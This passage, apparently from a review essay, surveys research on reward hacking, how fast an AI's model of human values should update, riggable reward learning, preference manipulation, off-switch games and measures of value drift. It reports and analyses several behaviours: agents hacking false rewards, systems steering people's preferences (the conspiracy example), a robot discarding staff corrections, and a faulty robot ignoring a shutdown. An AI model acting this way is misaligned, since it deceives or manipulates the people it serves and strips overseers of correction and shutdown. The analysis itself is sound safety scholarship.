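A simpler version of MCVL, which compared the policies before and after each single update, didn't reliably prevent hacking in Box Moving. The dock example shows why. Suppose a delivery is worth 0.84, and the value estimate for backing into the dock starts at 0 and closes a tenth of the gap to 5 at each update. After the first update the estimate is 0.5, so the robot still prefers deliveries and the two policies tie, which counts as a pass. After the second update the estimate is 0.95, and the policy switches to the dock. This change also passes, because the value estimate is now higher for the dock than for a delivery and the reward model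 has been learning from the same false reward.

A longer forecast avoids this problem because the copy's policy has time to change while the networks that score it stay fixed. In the main Box Moving experiments, each copy trained for 500 updates, although the agent's own training after the initial phase lasted only 1,000 steps. When the forecast was too short, MCVL missed some harmful experiences, and the agent still learned to hack, but took longer to do so.

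An early version of the forecast trained a copy of the current policy with the new experience and compared it with the original. The copy sometimes scored higher just because it had trained for longer, which hid the harm from the new experience. Comparing it with a second copy trained without that experience solved the problem.

Another experiment removed the test and froze the reward model after the initial training, while the policy and value estimate kept learning from its predictions. This agent matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks. On those five, fixed values worked about as well as cautiously updated ones, evidently because the starting data already contained enough information about the intended reward. Those five tasks therefore provide little evidence of how well MCVL learns new values that an agent needs.

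True performance collapsed on Absent Supervisor with the frozen reward model, and nine of ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. The frozen model evidently contained errors that the policy learned to exploit. True performance also fell on Tomato Watering, but that comparison is unfair because MCVL's test used a simulation that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. In one Ant run, the policy pushed its predicted return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

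Discarding every experience with a surprising reward also threw away useful experiences in Box Moving, and the agent never reached the best performance. Storing rejected experiences with a large negative reward was less effective than discarding them. The forecast copies learned from the penalties to avoid the hack, so later tests couldn't show where a new hacking experience would lead.

### Starting data, computation and mistaken values

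MCVL needs starting data without hacking. With no initial training, it did no better than the ordinary method in Box Moving, while 300 updates on clean data were enough for every run to avoid hacking. For the gridworlds, the clean data came from versions of the tasks with the loophole removed, so the designers had to know about the loophole in advance. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the false reward. If the starting data already rewards the wrong behavior, the test can approve it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. A reward model that had learned to value boosts would not penalize this behavior.

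The test also becomes less reliable when the agent's surroundings differ from the starting data. Raising the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten changed only the visuals, but it made the reward model's predictions less accurate and MCVL less consistent at catching harmful experiences.

Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. A single test for Ant involves 20,000 updates and 200,000 simulated steps, so the slowdown was this small only because most experiences didn't trigger a test. The main experiments also scored policies in the true simulator, except for Tomato Watering, which used a simulator that showed the tomatoes' real state. A hospital can't try out two policies on its wards every time the robot gets a surprising reward, so it would need a learned simulation. Opryshko and colleagues tested a learned simulation only in Box Moving, where it worked.

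Finally, MCVL can prevent the correction of a mistaken value. Suppose the hospital robot's reward model still has no penalty for bumping into patients, so the waiting-room trip scores 0.86 and the corridor trip 0.84. Staff now start deducting 0.5 for a bump. The first deduction differs from the reward model's prediction and triggers a test. The copy trained with the deduction takes the corridor and scores 0.84, while the copy trained without it takes the waiting room and scores 0.86. MCVL therefore discards the deduction, although the waiting-room trip is really worth only 0.36. The guarantee still holds because the reward model's score for that trip is 0.5 too high, which makes the margin at least 1.0, and the correction would have improved the true return by only 0.48.

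Unlike the agent that collected rocks, this robot wouldn't avoid the people trying to correct it, because MCVL doesn't change how the agent explores. But it would discard their correction after receiving it. Designers could exempt staff feedback from the test and use it to update the reward model directly, but they would need a reliable way to distinguish that feedback from a faulty sensor's output. The test treats both the same way, as surprising rewards that lead to behaviour that scores lower under the robot's present values.

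## How fast a model of human values should change as capability grows

A robot that ignores the reward deductions staff make when it bumps into patients corrects its values too slowly, but one that learned from every surprising reward would end up backing into its charging dock all day. According to the theory, a critic should learn fast enough, relative to the policy, that its errors shrink instead of growing. This applies to a model of human values only if those values resemble a critic's target.

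### Where human values differ from a critic's target

For a fixed policy and reward, a simple critic has one right answer to learn. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that human values have no such answer, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A system could keep its objectives separate and rule out only options that are worse than another option on every objective. It would still have to choose among the rest, and Spizzirri argues that any systematic way of choosing implicitly weights the objectives. This objection is strongest for deep conflicts. People don't need to rank liberty against equality to know that a delivery robot shouldn't knock patients over, so a value model can still have a clear target for many everyday questions.

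Experience also corrects a critic's mistakes. A value model learns from people's choices, and Spizzirri points out that a recorded choice is the same whether it expresses a moral commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding. More comparisons average out random mistakes, but they don't show which choices people would stand by.

The third difference is how the policy changes the learning target. When an actor-critic policy changes, the true values change with it, and the critic should follow. An AI system can also change what people say they want, by informing them, wearing them down or deceiving them. A value model that closely tracks people's stated preferences will follow them in all three cases, and the two-timescale theorem does not distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

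Some papers do discuss relative speed for advanced AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap between the capability of AI systems and society's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki call this conceptual shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed measure, and note that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin. Their formula also covers control in general and gives no learning rate for a value model. Applying two-timescale theory to human values is therefore an analogy that can suggest what to check but can't prove how fast the value model should learn.

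### The case for updating quickly

Spizzirri mainly argues that a set of values becomes dangerous when it stops updating while the system it governs keeps changing the world. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later learns to write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or accurate, and the original training doesn't settle which because nobody needed the distinction before. Consent can become ambiguous in the same way. A user may approve an action only because an assistant has built up an emotional bond with them, and a rule that asks for explicit approval would count this as consent.

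If capable systems create such cases faster, their value models need more frequent correction. But Spizzirri also argues that retraining on new preference data doesn't solve the problem when people express those preferences in the old terms. A hospital that keeps asking staff whether the robot's explanations are clear won't learn whether they are true, however often it retrains the model, so it also has to change its questions.

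*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training schedule that keeps people involved. A highly capable planner breaks a hard task into parts that a human-level AI can solve and judge. Developers regularly realign the human-level AI with people's current values, then use its judgements to train the planner on a set of hard tasks. Mai and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and it assumes that acceptable parts add up to an acceptable whole. In their example, the parts of a task are asking each guest for restaurant preferences, booking tables and finding a restaurant that suits everyone. Each part is harmless, but an agent that books before it compares preferences makes several unwanted reservations.

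The schedule alternates between the two kinds of training, with no derived rate for either. Corrections would have to come more often if a more capable planner changed more in each round, as with refreshing a reward model.

Faster updating also makes value estimates noisier. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) notes that values evolve, as when people become more concerned about the environment, but that people also often make short-term compromises and later return to their values. It describes an employee who cares about transparency but withholds information from a client during a negotiation, on a manager's instructions. Suppose an assistant rates the importance of transparency to this employee at 1 and treats the incident as an observation of 0. With a step size of 0.5, this one incident lowers the estimate to 0.5. A step size of 0.05 lowers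 it only to 0.95, and a lasting change of mind would still show up over the following months.

### An agent that steers what it learns

A capable agent may also influence the evidence its value model learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. In the paper's terms, a learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn. In an uninfluenceable process, facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, and the agent can only discover it.

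Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. In a small gridworld, reaching some money earns 10 if the right career is banking, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 if it is medicine. Each move subtracts 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives both careers equal weight. The father is nearer than the mother, but the mother's answer counts as correct. The last column shows a second agent, whose reward function is always the one the mother would name if asked.

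| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Score by its own learned reward | Score by the mother's answer | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

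In the first row, the agent already correctly predicts what its mother will say but wastes moves on asking, because only her spoken answer changes its reward. In the second, it correctly predicts that both parents would say medicine and avoids them, because half the reward for banking is more than the full reward for medicine. A larger step size for its value model would not help, since the model receives no new information.

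The second agent avoids these faults because its actions can't change what the mother would have said. Armstrong and colleagues generalize this remedy by having the agent pursue the reward that people would have chosen if nobody had switched the agent on. Designers then have to define that imaginary situation precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This warning conflicts with Spizzirri's advice to keep values open to revision.

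The conflict is less severe for agents that don't plan around their own learning, such as the diamond-collecting agent described by Everitt and colleagues. They can accept frequent corrections without trying to influence those corrections, although they may still affect people's judgements by accident.

### People whose preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when an AI system changes the people it learns from. It models this as a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change at every step, partly because of the system's actions.

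In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates the conspiracy content at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates it at 100. A system that maximises Bob's rating at each moment scores −100, 100 and 100 over three steps, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step on. Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would prevent this. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They note that regular retraining may not end it, because a believer will keep asking for the same content.

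"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to decide whose preferences count, including a person's initial, current and final ones. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In the paper's example of Bob, a user whose preferences the system can change, that rules out every policy except doing nothing. Shortening the period over which the system plans is only a partial solution, because it removes the incentive to change Bob's preferences but can encourage clickbait, which earns reward immediately and reduces trust later.

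A made-up example shows how the learning speed of a value model matters here. Suppose hospital staff who have never seen the robot hit anyone would accept one bump a week, and every weekly bump they live with raises the number they accept by half a bump. The value model's estimate of the acceptable number is w, and the robot uses the whole allowance. If a is the model's learning speed per month, then

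dw/dt = a(1 + 0.5w − w)

The estimate starts at w = 1 and rises towards 2, twice what staff would have accepted without the robot. The speed a doesn't affect this end point. With a = 1, the estimate is halfway there in 1.4 months, and with a = 0.1 it takes 14 months. A slow value model gives the hospital more time to notice the trend but doesn't stop it. A frozen model would stop it, but also wouldn't update when staff changed their minds for good reasons, such as the arrival of frail patients.

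An outside comparison would help more than any choice of a. The hospital could ask staff on a ward without a robot, who would still tolerate one bump a week. This resembles one of the eight options, which judges a system by the preferences people would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues object that this option gives up on AI that helps people improve their views, and that it can still encourage a system to influence people, for instance when someone may want to become a poet and then hate being one.

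### Update frequency decides who leads

Relative speed can also determine whether a system adapts to people or people adapt to the system. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, such as spammers who rewrite their emails to get past a filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the best way around it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, they have to choose emails that will do well after the filter has adapted to them.

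If the gap in speed is large enough, the slower side is therefore the leader and the faster side is the follower. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow algorithm ends at the best outcome it can reach as leader, while with a fast one, the people lead. Their results assume that both sides learn well and that each side's losses have a suitable shape.

Following can benefit the algorithm too. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts an outcome from people's characteristics, and people can alter those characteristics by up to a fixed amount B to raise their predicted score. With B = 2, no noise and a true relationship of strength 1, their formulas give these results:

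| Who leads | Algorithm's loss | People's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| People | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both sides do better when people lead, unless B is 1 or less, in which case the order makes no difference. In other problems, either side may prefer to lead or to follow.

These results seem to favour a value model that updates faster than people adapt, because this lets people set the direction. But the policy also adapts to the value model. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-sharing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then log back on. A policy that plans across many updates could similarly exploit a fast value model by producing evidence that leads to the updates it prefers. If the value model is slow instead, the policy has time to learn to exploit its mistakes, as in reward hacking. A critic can more safely update faster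 than the actor, because the actor gains nothing from misleading it about a reward that stays fixed.

The theory also takes people's goals as given. That fits the drivers, who want higher fares throughout, but Bob's goals change, so being the leader doesn't protect him from the system's influence.

### When to stop asking

The speed of a value model also affects how long an agent defers to human judgement. Suppose an action is good, worth +1, with probability p, and otherwise bad, worth −1. An overseer can allow or block it, but makes the wrong decision with probability e. If the agent acts alone, it expects

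p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If it defers, the overseer allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so it expects

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Deferring is better than acting alone as long as p is below 1 − e. It is better than doing nothing as long as p is above e. With e = 0.1, the results are:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
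| 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The agent has to rely on its own estimate of p. If the true probability is 0.70 but its value model gives 0.95, it will act alone because it expects to earn 0.90 that way and 0.85 by deferring. It will earn 0.40 on average, when deferring would have earned 0.60.

A fast value model can reach this point after very little evidence. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5 and moves a fraction a of the way to 1 whenever a review finds that an action was good, and the same fraction of the way to 0 when it was bad. With a = 0.5, three good actions in a row take the estimate past 0.9. If 70% of actions are good, there is a 34% chance that the first three are all good. With a = 0.1, it takes sixteen good actions in a row from the start, and the chance of that is 0.3%. A lucky streak could still push the slower estimate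 past 0.9 later. If reviews end when deference ends, nothing will bring the estimate back down after that.

As capability grows, the policy proposes new kinds of action, so last year's record of good actions is weaker evidence about p, and the overseer may understand the new actions less well. If e rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent stops deferring at p = 0.7 instead of 0.9. That is the right response to a worse overseer if the agent's estimate is accurate, but if the estimate is inflated, it removes the check when it matters most. The agent's confidence should therefore fall when the policy starts doing unfamiliar things, and better tools for the overseer may help more than a different learning rate.

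### The off switch and a wrong model

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general version of this argument. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Its objective is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. If the person always decides correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better when the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. In the two-outcome example with a perfect overseer, the advantage of proposing is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99.

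A robot that is completely certain of the person's utility will defer only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this acceptable in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool can be certain of what it should do, and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 10% of the time on actions worth +1 or −1 would err only 0.14% of the time on actions worth +3 or −3. The robot should therefore defer on the higher-stakes actions until it is 99.86% sure of the right choice.

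Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this protection depends on the robot's model being right. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns a person's reward function by interacting with them. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected total is negative whatever the person does.

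An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates an expected value of 54 for carrying on. More evidence doesn't help either, because the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover the sign error. Even if it quickly learns which of the two outcomes is coming, it can still value the bad one at 54. Carey instead proposes hard-coding the response to a shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which earns a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. Even this fails if the robot finds a route to the risky outcome that avoids the off switch.

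Researchers disagree about whether a robot should ever override a mistaken order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Milli and colleagues see such overrides as a benefit of value learning, while Carey sees them as a flaw. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. Two of these are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed, and real hospitals would regularly break both.

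One way to avoid the dispute is to make the agent obey shutdown commands regardless of the value model's confidence. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet a standard set of five requirements for accepting correction in every environment it considers. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order, with the safety rewards ranked above the task reward. The model of human values could then change as fast as the evidence warrants without affecting whether the agent obeys shutdown commands.

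### Do capabilities or values carry further?

How often a value model needs correcting also depends on whether good values persist when a system becomes much more capable. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, by Byrnes, reviews a long dispute about this. A sharp left turn is a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that capabilities generalise further than values do. In any field, false beliefs lead a system to make wrong predictions, and experience then corrects those beliefs. Nothing comparable corrects a system whose values fit its training but lead to bad outcomes in new situations. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, partly by giving them an appetite for food and sex. Modern humans still have these appetites, but they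 have invented contraception and mostly don't try to maximise their number of children.

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope take the opposite view. In Byrnes's summary, people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. A system that has learned such preferences can apply them to actions far beyond its teachers' abilities, and it can ask or act cautiously when unsure.

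Byrnes thinks how fast a model of human values should change depends largely on how independently the system learns. Open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. If people take part at each stage, they can give their view of each new option as it appears. If the system runs the whole cycle alone, it keeps creating situations that its training never covered, and its motives may not persist in them. In 2025, Byrnes judged that public models didn't yet complete this cycle to any significant degree, and mentioned that AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved several, so that part is out of date. But mathematics has proof checkers, and no equivalent exists for values.

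The optimists argue about what a system can know, while the pessimists are mainly concerned with what will continue to motivate it. Both can be right, as with the robot that knows patients dislike being jostled but jostles them anyway. In such cases, a value model that learns faster makes better predictions, but behaviour improves only if those predictions govern the policy. Byrnes leans towards pessimism and doubts that human supervision will keep pace. A commenter on the review replies that capabilities may grow gradually enough for developers to fix problems in each new generation of models, though this depends on early failures being visible.

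### Capability gained per unit of drift

If developers could measure how much a system's values shift as it improves, they could slow or stop training when the shift became too large. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a ratio for this purpose:

ratio = (current quality − initial quality) / drift

Sahoo and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its answers to 189 problems for up to 20 cycles, with prompts based on the quality and drift of its earlier attempts. Drift is a weighted sum of changes since the start in the answers' meaning (weight 0.38), overall distribution (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The last column below divides the average gain by the average drift.

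| Task | Gain in quality | Drift | Reported ratio | Gain divided by drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.123 | 0.320 | 0.671 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | 0.116 | 0.330 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Truthful answers | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.599 | 0.07 |

The reported ratios don't match the formula. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but for truthfulness the reported figure is about eight times the ratio of averages, and Sahoo and colleagues don't explain why. Truthfulness improved almost as efficiently as code by the reported figures, but the averages show it gaining only about a fifth as much as code per unit of drift. All 170 violations of the rules for answers also occurred in the truthfulness task, and more than half were fabrications.

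Sahoo and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how drift accumulates. They assume that each cycle carries over a share L of the existing drift and adds L times the average gain in quality, μ. If L is below 1, drift levels off at

Lμ/(1 − L)

With L = 0.8 and a gain of 0.05 per cycle, drift settles at 0.2. Doubling the gain doubles the drift to 0.4, close to the 0.44 at which the system stops. This is closer than the capability–control gap to a formula that links the speed of improvement to a safe limit. However, the carry-over rule is an assumption, and the formula describes changes in answers, not values.

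That is the measure's main weakness. Correcting a false answer counts as drift because it changes the meaning. Removing the word "not" from a safety warning hardly affects its vocabulary or format, so the measure may barely detect it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model has bad values, low drift only shows that it has kept them. They also warn that a system built to evade the measure might succeed. The hospital robot would score well if it got faster at its old route through the waiting room, but would accumulate drift if it learned to avoid the patients.
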